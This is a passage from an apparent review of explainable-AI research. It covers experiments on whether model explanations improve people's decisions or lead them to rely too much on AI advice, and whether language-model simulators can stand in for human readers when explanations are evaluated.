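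Bhatt and colleagues spoke to executives, engineers and academics, so the interviews are good evidence about who was left out, but not about what those people wanted. Most of the organisations in the main group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies responsible uses of AI, so they were probably more interested in transparency than other organisations usually are. The balance may also have changed since 2019.

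There is less recent evidence, but it suggests that a stated commitment to explainability still doesn't determine what gets built. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of people who build news recommendation systems, cites 22 earlier interviews that Cools conducted at the BBC. The BBC's policies called for explainability, but its teams interpreted and applied this differently.

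An explanation that everyone understands could still help some people much more than others. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop where 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers discussed such problems. One example was a tool that decides on applications to rent apartments. Participants expected brokers and well-informed applicants to use its explanations to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants went on being rejected. The workshop did not test this prediction, but an applicant who can't raise her income would gain little from learning that it was too low.

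### Data scientists and the charts they trust

Engineers may be the main audience for explanations, but they don't necessarily understand them. *Gamut* (2019) describes a visual tool built to study how data scientists interpret models. The data scientists interpreted models for various reasons and adapted explanations to their audience, often trading simplicity against completeness. They also asked to use the tool in their own work. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use two interpretability tools to find mistakes in *Interpreting Interpretability*.

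One tool was the SHAP software. The other showed a generalised additive model (GAM), which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the curves' values, so a person can inspect each curve separately. Kaur and colleagues trained models on old US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They built in six problems like those data scientists had described in earlier interviews. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. This produced a suspicious spike at age 38 in the model's predictions.

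Kaur and colleagues then watched 11 data scientists from a large technology company explore the data and the model with one of the tools. They counted a problem as found if the person expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

| Problem | People who noticed it, of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data was from 1994 | 10 |
| A few wrong predictions are not enough to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
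| Two features that recorded the same thing | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Several names for the same type of employer | 1 |

People noticed about two and a half of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One did not know why there was a spike at 38 but decided that it "makes sense" because the chart clearly showed it. Several trusted the tools because they were popular. One participant, who admitted not fully understanding SHAP values, assumed there must be a reason the tool showed them.

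A survey of 197 data scientists tested this on a larger scale. Some saw the real charts, and others saw charts on which Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. The false charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less confident in the explanations or less willing to deploy the model. Overall, about two-thirds of people rated the model as more ready for use than not. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

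People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, but the two tools explained different models, so the charts may not account for all of the difference. Every participant had a tool, so the study can't show whether they would have found more problems without one. Participants worked with unfamiliar data and would not have to deal with the model afterwards, so they might have been more careful in their own jobs.

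Even so, the study is a reason to be wary of relying on what people say they want. These data scientists had the expertise the tools were designed for, and many of them liked the charts. In an interview, they might well have asked for more charts like them.

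## Experiments on decisions made with explanations

A hospital that shows doctors a model's predictions usually hopes to improve their decisions, but an explanation that doctors like, or even understand, may not help.

In the standard experiment, some people make decisions alone, some also see a model's advice, and others see the advice with an explanation. Comparing the last two groups shows what the explanation adds. Experimenters also look separately at cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, because people who follow advice more often will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong.

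The invented figures below are for 100 yes-or-no decisions about loans. The model is right about 80 of them.

| What people see | Correct when the model is right (80 cases) | Correct when the model is wrong (20 cases) | Correct overall | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 62 | 13 | 75 | 69 |
| Advice | 70 | 12 | 82 | 78 |
| Advice and explanation | 74 | 8 | 82 | 86 |

The explanation makes people agree with the model in eight more cases. The model is right in four of these and wrong in the other four, so accuracy stays the same. An experimenter who measured only agreement, or who asked people how much they trusted the model, could wrongly conclude that the explanation improved people's decisions.

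The result also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the model is right in a share $p$ of yes-or-no cases. If an explanation raises the rate at which people follow right advice by $\Delta r$, and the rate at which they follow wrong advice by $\Delta o$, their accuracy changes by

$$p\,\Delta r-(1-p)\,\Delta o.$$

In the table, the model is right 80 percent of the time. With an explanation, people follow right advice 5 percentage points more often and wrong advice 20 points more often, so the overall change in their accuracy is $0.8\times5-0.2\times20=0$. If the model were right 95 percent of the time and people behaved the same way, the change would be $0.95\times5-0.05\times20=3.75$ points. The explanation would then seem to help, even though it would still make people worse at catching the model's mistakes.

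### Advice from a model no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that earlier experiments had mostly used models much more accurate than the participants. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy alone and 75 per cent with the model's help, but the model alone was 87 per cent accurate. Explanations had brought people closer to the model's accuracy, but they could have matched it by accepting all its predictions.

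The more demanding aim is complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. To give people a fair chance at this, Bansal and colleagues chose questions that the model and the average person answered about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 in each condition passed the screening. The participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They earned a bonus for high scores, but copying the model on the reviews was not enough to earn it.

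One group that received advice saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that LIME had picked out as evidence for the answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers wrote based on a test-preparation book.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the model alone 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted evidence 88 per cent. On all three tasks, people who received advice were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing just the model's answer and confidence.

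Explaining the model's answer generally made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the invented table. On the book reviews, though, explanations improved accuracy when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to be wary of the model. The choice of cases can strongly affect the results of such experiments. When Dinu and colleagues asked people to compare pricing models, differences in difficulty between the examples had a larger effect than almost anything else they analyzed.

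Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people more critical by highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Accuracy also did not improve when a researcher rather than LIME chose the passages to highlight in the beer reviews, although the share of people who called the explanations useful rose from 38 to 53 per cent.

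Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the model. Bansal and colleagues read a sample of participants' accounts of what they had done. About 42 per cent of those shown explanations mentioned using them, but only 5 per cent mentioned using them to check the model's reasoning. Some used the highlights to skim the review faster.

The participants were lay people doing short tasks, and they saw the advice before they had formed an opinion. It was also hard for explanations to add a benefit in this comparison, because a person who sees that the model is only 63 per cent confident already has a reason to be careful.

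### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Clinicians might be better than online workers at recognising a bad explanation of a medical prediction. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. They saw advice from ordinary models and from deliberately biased ones, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

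Without advice, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from the ordinary models raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. Advice from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps.

The heatmaps were supposed to reveal the bias by highlighting areas unrelated to the diagnosis. They reduced the harm by only about two points, which was not statistically significant, although the experiment could not rule out a benefit of up to about seven points. Heatmaps are also poorly suited to revealing this kind of bias, because they can show that a model relied on an odd part of an X-ray but not that it was responding to the patient's age.

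### Predicting the model against making one's own decision

Many of the experiments on complexity and structure asked people to predict a model's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the results of such experiments carry over to decisions. The study used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75 per cent accuracy, whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate.

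The AI explained its answers in two ways. One explanation showed four plates of food that it classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either could reveal a mistake. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four similar plates revealed the error.

In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the second, other people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them received both advice and explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

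| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

The results of the prediction task did not indicate that showing similar plates would help people resist wrong advice. People's preferences were no more reliable. Those who predicted the AI's output preferred the similar plates, while those who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the list of ingredients, even though it made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

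Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. People have to study an AI's explanations to predict its output from them, but they can ignore the explanations when making a decision. In a smaller study, the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while making decisions. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay more attention.

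The prediction task showed participants the true fat content of each meal, so someone who ignored the explanations and always expected the AI to be right would have scored about 75 per cent, compared with the participants' average of 64. A prediction task that penalised this shortcut might have been a better guide to how people would make decisions.

Unlike Bansal and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that explanations raised overall accuracy, from 68 per cent with advice alone to 74 per cent. But only 19 people had advice alone, and they did not see the AI's confidence. People without any advice were right 46 per cent of the time, while always copying the AI would have given 75 per cent accuracy. The 63 per cent accuracy on cases where copying would have been a mistake is therefore clearer evidence that an explanation helped.

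### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit of being right, and accept the advice when checking isn't worth the trouble. By their account, explanations often fail to prevent overreliance because they don't make checking much easier. For example, estimating the fat in a meal from an explanation that lists its ingredients takes nearly as much work as estimating it from the photograph.

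In a simplified case where an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and checking would catch every mistake, checking raises a person's chance of being right by 20 percentage points. Checking is then worth 0.2 cents on average if the bonus for a correct answer is 1 cent, and 10 cents if the bonus is 50 cents. An explanation that makes checking quicker has a similar effect to a higher bonus, because the effort no longer outweighs the gain.

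Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory with mazes, in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. It explained its suggestion by highlighting a path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

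The first study compared mazes of three sizes. Highlighted paths made no detectable difference to overreliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in medium ones, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, highlighted paths reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.

The next study presented the same path as written directions ("left, left, up"), which people had to trace through the maze themselves. Overreliance was higher than with highlighted paths and no different from overreliance with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In another study, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

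These results are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable. But the maze task was an unusually favourable case, because anyone can recognise a wall and every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. Clinicians using the biased pneumonia model had nothing so easy to check.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, turn this idea into a general rule. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it allows them to verify the advice. They compare a maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose an AI is right with probability $a$, a person working alone is right with probability $h$, and the explanation lets the person recognise every correct answer. If the person solves the remaining cases alone, their combined accuracy is

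$$a+(1-a)h.$$

Even an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time would raise the accuracy of a person who is right 80 per cent of the time to $0.1+0.9\times0.8=0.82$.

The same form of explanation can let readers verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it judges a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, which may say that the film was terrible.

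Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five, including tests with mazes and trivia questions. All five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 tests, 21 did not show it, and three showed it both with and without explanations. This pattern fits the rule very well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known. A stricter test would have someone classify them before the experiments.

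For an isolated decision, they consider verifiability more important than correctness. The highlighted path in a maze would be just as useful if the AI had found the exit by another method and drawn the path afterwards. In Miller's terms, such a path can work purely as a justification.

Many important decisions leave little to verify, because nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend or whether Ann, the loan applicant, will repay. Fok and Weld point out that this also complicates the usual definition of overreliance. Suppose two applicants have identical records and the AI advises against lending to either. If one would have repaid and the other would have defaulted, the definition counts following the advice as a mistake in the first case but not in the second, although nobody could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether a person followed the AI when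 it was more likely than that person to be right.

### Explanations that anticipate the person's choice

An explanation that doesn't help someone check a piece of advice might still teach them to make better decisions later. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether contrastive explanations do this. They cite earlier evidence that ordinary advice with explanations did not improve people's own skill, even when the explanations contained facts people could have learned from.

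Instead of asking people which alternative they had in mind (the foil), as Miller suggested, Buçinca and colleagues predicted it with a system in four parts:

1. One model chooses the AI's recommendation.
2. Another model, trained on people's past decisions, predicts what an average person would choose.
3. A third component finds the respects in which the two choices differ.
4. A language model turns these differences into a short text.

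The task was to choose an exercise for an imaginary person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system predicts that many people would choose resistance training for her, and the AI recommends pilates. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would list everything in favour of pilates, including that it is gentle and usually takes place indoors in groups.

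The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. One group had no AI, and another had ordinary explanations. The other three had contrastive explanations, each with a different foil: the predicted foil, a random foil, or the choice the participant had already made.

People who saw the predicted foil improved their own decision-making skill significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. They also improved more than people who saw random foils, but this difference was only marginally significant, so the benefit may come partly from seeing any comparison or from reading a shorter text.

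Using each person's actual choice as the foil did not lead to significantly better learning or accuracy than using a predicted choice. But people who had to choose first felt less competent and less in control, perhaps because the AI then seemed to be correcting them. With a predicted foil, a designer doesn't have to ask people for their choice first. However, the prediction was the same for everyone, so it must have been wrong for some people.

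Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only over a short period. The task also suited the method, because a scoring rule determined the best choice and people could learn this rule from a few comparisons. An exercise expert had helped design the rule. It is less clear that a loan officer could learn to predict defaults in the same way, because defaults depend partly on chance.

### What explanations add on average

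In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that they could compare experiments that had used different measures.

People with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g=-0.23$). The difference supports Bansal and colleagues' complaint about comparing people who use AI only with people working alone.

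Providing explanations had no significant effect on either comparison, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both ($g=0.46$), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g=-0.54$).

One set of experiments illustrates this, because it used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

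| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, what people already know may matter more than whether they are given an explanation.

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to put less emphasis on explanations, which goes further than their evidence. The analysis compared experiments that had explanations with experiments that did not, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and models. It also grouped every kind of explanation together, so any benefit from the few that let people verify the advice could be hidden by the many that do not. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on such differences, but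 they had too few studies to detect this. The result is strong evidence against expecting just any explanation to improve decisions, but it does not show that all explanations are useless.

The analysis also predates most research on explanations written by language models. The GPT-4 experiment by He and colleagues gives little reason to expect better results from fluency alone. An approach similar to Miller's proposed evaluative AI is more promising. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which a language model gave evidence both for and against a claim, which reduced overreliance on its wrong verdicts.

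### Predicting, checking and learning

What a useful explanation has to contain depends on the observer's goal. Suppose a fitness trainer uses the exercise system. To predict its recommendations, she needs to know how it weighs intensity, goals and preferences. To check its advice for Natalie, she needs facts she can confirm herself, such as what Natalie asked for and what pilates does. To choose better without the system, she needs to learn where her own judgement goes wrong. An explanation that compares pilates with resistance training will teach her something if she would have chosen resistance training, but a colleague who would have chosen pilates anyway may learn nothing from it.

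These goals also require different degrees of correctness. The trainer can check the advice about Natalie using an explanation that doesn't describe how the system chose pilates. If she uses the same explanation to predict the system's advice for other people, her predictions may be badly wrong. A data scientist looking for flaws in the system needs a correct explanation even more, because a convincing justification could hide the flaw.

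Most of the evidence for these differences comes from separate experiments that differed in their tasks as well as their goals. The food experiments come closest to a direct comparison because they used nearly the same explanations for predicting an AI and for making decisions with it. In Vasilyeva and colleagues' experiments, changing the task shifted people's ratings only slightly, but in the food experiments it reversed which explanation most people preferred. Nobody in the food experiments had to learn from the AI and then decide without it.

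Some people also want to change a model's prediction, as Ann does when she hopes to be approved next year. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) changed the model instead of the explanation, training models to behave, near each case, more like the simple linear formulas that LIME uses to explain them. In a user study, people found it easier to change the predictions of a model trained this way than those of an ordinary one. The explanation must be correct near the case in question, because an applicant who acts on an inaccurate one may spend a year improving something that doesn't affect the prediction.

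## Tests that replace the human reader with a language model

Popowski and colleagues needed 1,250 people to test 25 algorithms. Experiments like this take time and money, so some researchers now replace the human reader with a large language model, which they call a simulator. The simulator receives an input and another model's output, with or without an explanation, and predicts what that model will do with a new input. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used five simulators to make about 1.26 million such predictions.

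The simulator predicts each output once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the share of its predictions that are correct, the value of the explanations is

$$\text{gain}=A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}.$$

Suppose a simulator predicts a lending model's decisions on 1,000 applicants. It gets 700 right without explanations and 760 right with them, so the gain is $0.76-0.70=0.06$, or 6 percentage points. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 100 predictions and made 40 correct ones wrong.

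A simulator that is already right 95 per cent of the time can gain at most 5 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}=\frac{0.06}{0.30}=0.20.$$

In this example, the explanations removed a fifth of the simulator's errors.

### From human readers to simulators

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations of their own answers. They defined the test for a human reader, who forms a mental model from one answer and its explanation and uses it to infer the language model's answers to other questions. A good explanation is general, so the reader can infer how the model will handle new inputs, and precise, so those inferences are correct.

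In one example, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. A reader can't infer from this whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't include the bill's weight. A reader who predicts the model's answer anyway is using their own knowledge.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), raise the same problem for simulation tests in general. They also cite a finding that models' explanations of themselves convinced people, but that more convincing explanations did not help them predict the model's behavior any better.

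*ALMANACS* (2023) automated the whole test and used it to compare four explanation methods on two language models. Averaged over all topics, none of the methods led to better predictions than giving no explanation. The explanations may have contained nothing useful, or the automated reader may have failed to use the information in them. *ALMANACS* calls evaluation with people the gold standard and offers the benchmark as a faster way to develop methods, not a full substitute for it.

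### Which explanations help a simulator

Mayne and colleagues obtained more positive results with newer models. They turned records from seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Eighteen language models answered the questions and explained their answers. The simulators then predicted each model's answer for a similar case, which usually differed from the first in one or two features. Changing two features at once can reveal whether an explanation conveys an interaction between them.

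Explanations made the simulators more accurate for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which removed 11 to 37 per cent of their errors. But about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five simulators to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would rather not take active measures, but it swerved when the men and women swapped places.

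Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared forms of explanation. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or declined if the passage didn't contain the answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each model would answer another question about the same passage. Some explanations named the sentence or word that a feature-attribution method had scored highest, and others were in the model's own words. The table gives the range of gains across the three models, counting only exact matches as correct.

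| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent English by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Reason the model gave after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Adding the most influential word to the sentence made the explanation less useful, although it removed no information. Combining several forms in Hase and Bansal's Composite explanation also gave people no clear benefit.

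Step-by-step reasoning improved the simulator's predictions most, but largely by helping it understand the passage. Reasoning from one of the models, Llama, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the gain didn't depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted. In one case, the simulator first predicted that a model would give the founding date of an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The passage, which the simulator already had, mentions only a Western one. When the simulator was given reasoning that included this fact, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

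Mayne and colleagues found better evidence that explanations can also carry information about a particular model. They replaced some models' explanations with those of a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped the simulators less, even when the other model was stronger. If explanations helped only by making the questions easier, a stronger model's explanations should have worked at least as well.

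Hong and Roth also tested another kind of automated reader, a small model trained to imitate the question-answering models. Step-by-step reasoning helped it too, but the gains from attributions followed a different pattern than with GPT-5-mini. A ranking of explanations can therefore depend on whether the automated reader is given them when it predicts or is trained on them beforehand.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compares three kinds of highlights (single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases) on four automated measures, including how well the highlights support simulation. A pair of phrases might link "the most populous county in the USA" in one part of the text with "Los Angeles County" in another, an interaction that single words can't show. Pairs of phrases did best on most of the measures, but single words did best on one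 test of correctness. Sun suggests combining the types in future work, though Hong and Roth's results show that a combination can do worse than its best part.

### How a simulator can bypass the explanation

A simulator may also ignore the explanation and do the original task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, looked for this using text classifiers, such as ones that sort film reviews by sentiment or biographies by occupation. The simulator read a description of the task, usually followed by 20 texts with the classifier's answers, and then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 more. Some prompts also included explanations, which were LIME's word scores, reasons written by a language model, or groups of words representing "concepts" found inside the classifier.

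The classifier misclassified half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent. Three of the four simulators averaged between about 64 and 68 per cent, with or without explanations in the prompt. Concepts generally added one to three points, LIME scores significantly helped only one simulator, and written reasons did not reliably help any. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation.

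On several datasets, simulators correctly predicted more than 70 per cent of the classifier's answers after reading only the task description and the names of the classes. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so even a simulator that predicted all of its correct answers must also have predicted more than 40 per cent of its mistakes, since $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.4=0.7$. The simulator had never seen any of the classifier's answers, so it probably tended to misclassify the same texts.

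The bypass is clearest in one set of longer film reviews, where the simulators judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. Given only the task description, every simulator matched the reviews' true sentiment more than 90 per cent of the time, but agreement with the classifier stayed between 45 and 53 per cent whatever the prompt contained. Telling one simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when it disagreed with them, generally lowered its scores.

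The quality of the explanation also made surprisingly little difference. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept relevant to dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Simulators scored 71.2 per cent with either method.

The explanations may have added little to what the simulators could already work out, and Poché and colleagues don't claim to have proved that simulators don't use them. The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator can't easily predict the answer without an explanation.

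An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, ConSim, tried to prevent the bypass by hiding the class names. A simulator that has to choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1" can't answer until it learns what they mean. But an explanation can reveal the names. Poché and colleagues tested one that only matched each label to its class name, for example Class_0 to "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation.

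They recommend including this uninformative explanation as a baseline that a method must beat to count as useful. They also recommend testing more cases that the classifier gets wrong, choosing tasks that simulators can't easily solve themselves, and reporting results separately for several simulators. Their simulators were fairly small and did not reason step by step before answering, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

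### People and simulators on the same questions

People can also make predictions without using the explanation, as when a birdwatcher predicts a bird classifier's output by identifying the birds. The best way to find out whether simulators are good substitutes for people is to give both the same test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, they might see GPT-4's answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and then predict its answer about a sports car.

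GPT-4's explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Two language models also took the test, using explanations from GPT-4 and two other models. GPT-3.5 gained about 30 points and GPT-4.1 about 15.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The volunteers had to guess when unsure, but the simulators could decline to answer, which counted as wrong. On one set of questions, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised GPT-4.1's score from 66.0 to 80.9 per cent. But without the explanations, GPT-4.1 attempted only 76.8 per cent of the questions, and with them it attempted 91.9 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 86.0 to 88.1 per cent. If it had guessed on the rest and got half of them right, its overall gain would have been about 7 points instead of 15.

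The simulators also differed from the volunteers on individual questions, giving the same prediction about 60 per cent of the time, when random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. Explanations helped the volunteers most, by 6 points, on follow-up questions that included extra background facts. GPT-4.1 gained least from GPT-4's explanations on these same questions, only one or two points. However, the volunteers answered 100 questions of each type in each condition, so a gain of 6 points differs from a gain of 2 by only four answers.

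### Simulators and the four factors

A simulator may know a lot about medicine, lending and film reviews, while a patient or loan applicant may know about only one of these or none. Information that would be new to the patient may therefore add nothing for the simulator. The results also depend on which simulator the researcher chooses, as the tests with Llama-3.1-8B showed.

A language model used in place of a human reader has only the goal in its prompt, which is to predict an output. People may also hope to get a loan or want to finish early, and they choose what to read. In a fact-checking experiment in Sun's thesis, participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and they relied on this evidence more than on any other source, including the AI's explanations. Even a perfect simulator of people's predictions might be a poor guide to their decisions, since people in Buçinca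 and colleagues' food experiments preferred different explanations for predicting and for deciding.

Complexity also affects simulators and people differently. In Hong and Roth's comparison of explanation forms, naming three influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. A simulator can process a long explanation at once, but people did worst at predicting apartment prices when they saw all eight coefficients. An ordinary simulator lacks the human-like memory limits and time penalty of CoXAM, the computer model of how people read rules and weights, so it may favour explanations that are too long for people.

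Simulators are most useful for studying structure, because a researcher can easily present the same information in dozens of ways. Even then, the results may not reflect what matters to people. Fluent rewriting did little to help GPT-5-mini, but a person might find a fluent sentence easier to follow than a template. The rewriting may also have removed useful details, since the instructions asked for a single concise sentence.

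A simulator could still rank explanations correctly even if they helped it far more than they help people. If it could pick out the best three of 50 designs, researchers would need to test only those three with people. So far, the evidence that simulators can do this comes mainly from comparing them with other simulators. When Hong and Roth repeated part of their comparison with DeepSeek-R1, step-by-step reasoning again came first and the most influential sentence was again the best form of attribution. But simulators can agree for the wrong reason if they share a shortcut. Three of the simulators in Poché and colleagues' study gave the same prediction about 85 per cent of the time.

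A better test would give people and simulators the same explanations, including some useless or misleading ones, and require both to answer every question. Researchers could then compare how the explanations ranked for people and for simulators. They would need enough participants to split into two groups and check that both groups ranked the explanations in roughly the same order, because a simulator can't be expected to match a human ranking that changes from one group to the next. They should also repeat the test with different audiences and with longer explanations, where the simulator's knowledge and capacity are most likely to change the order.
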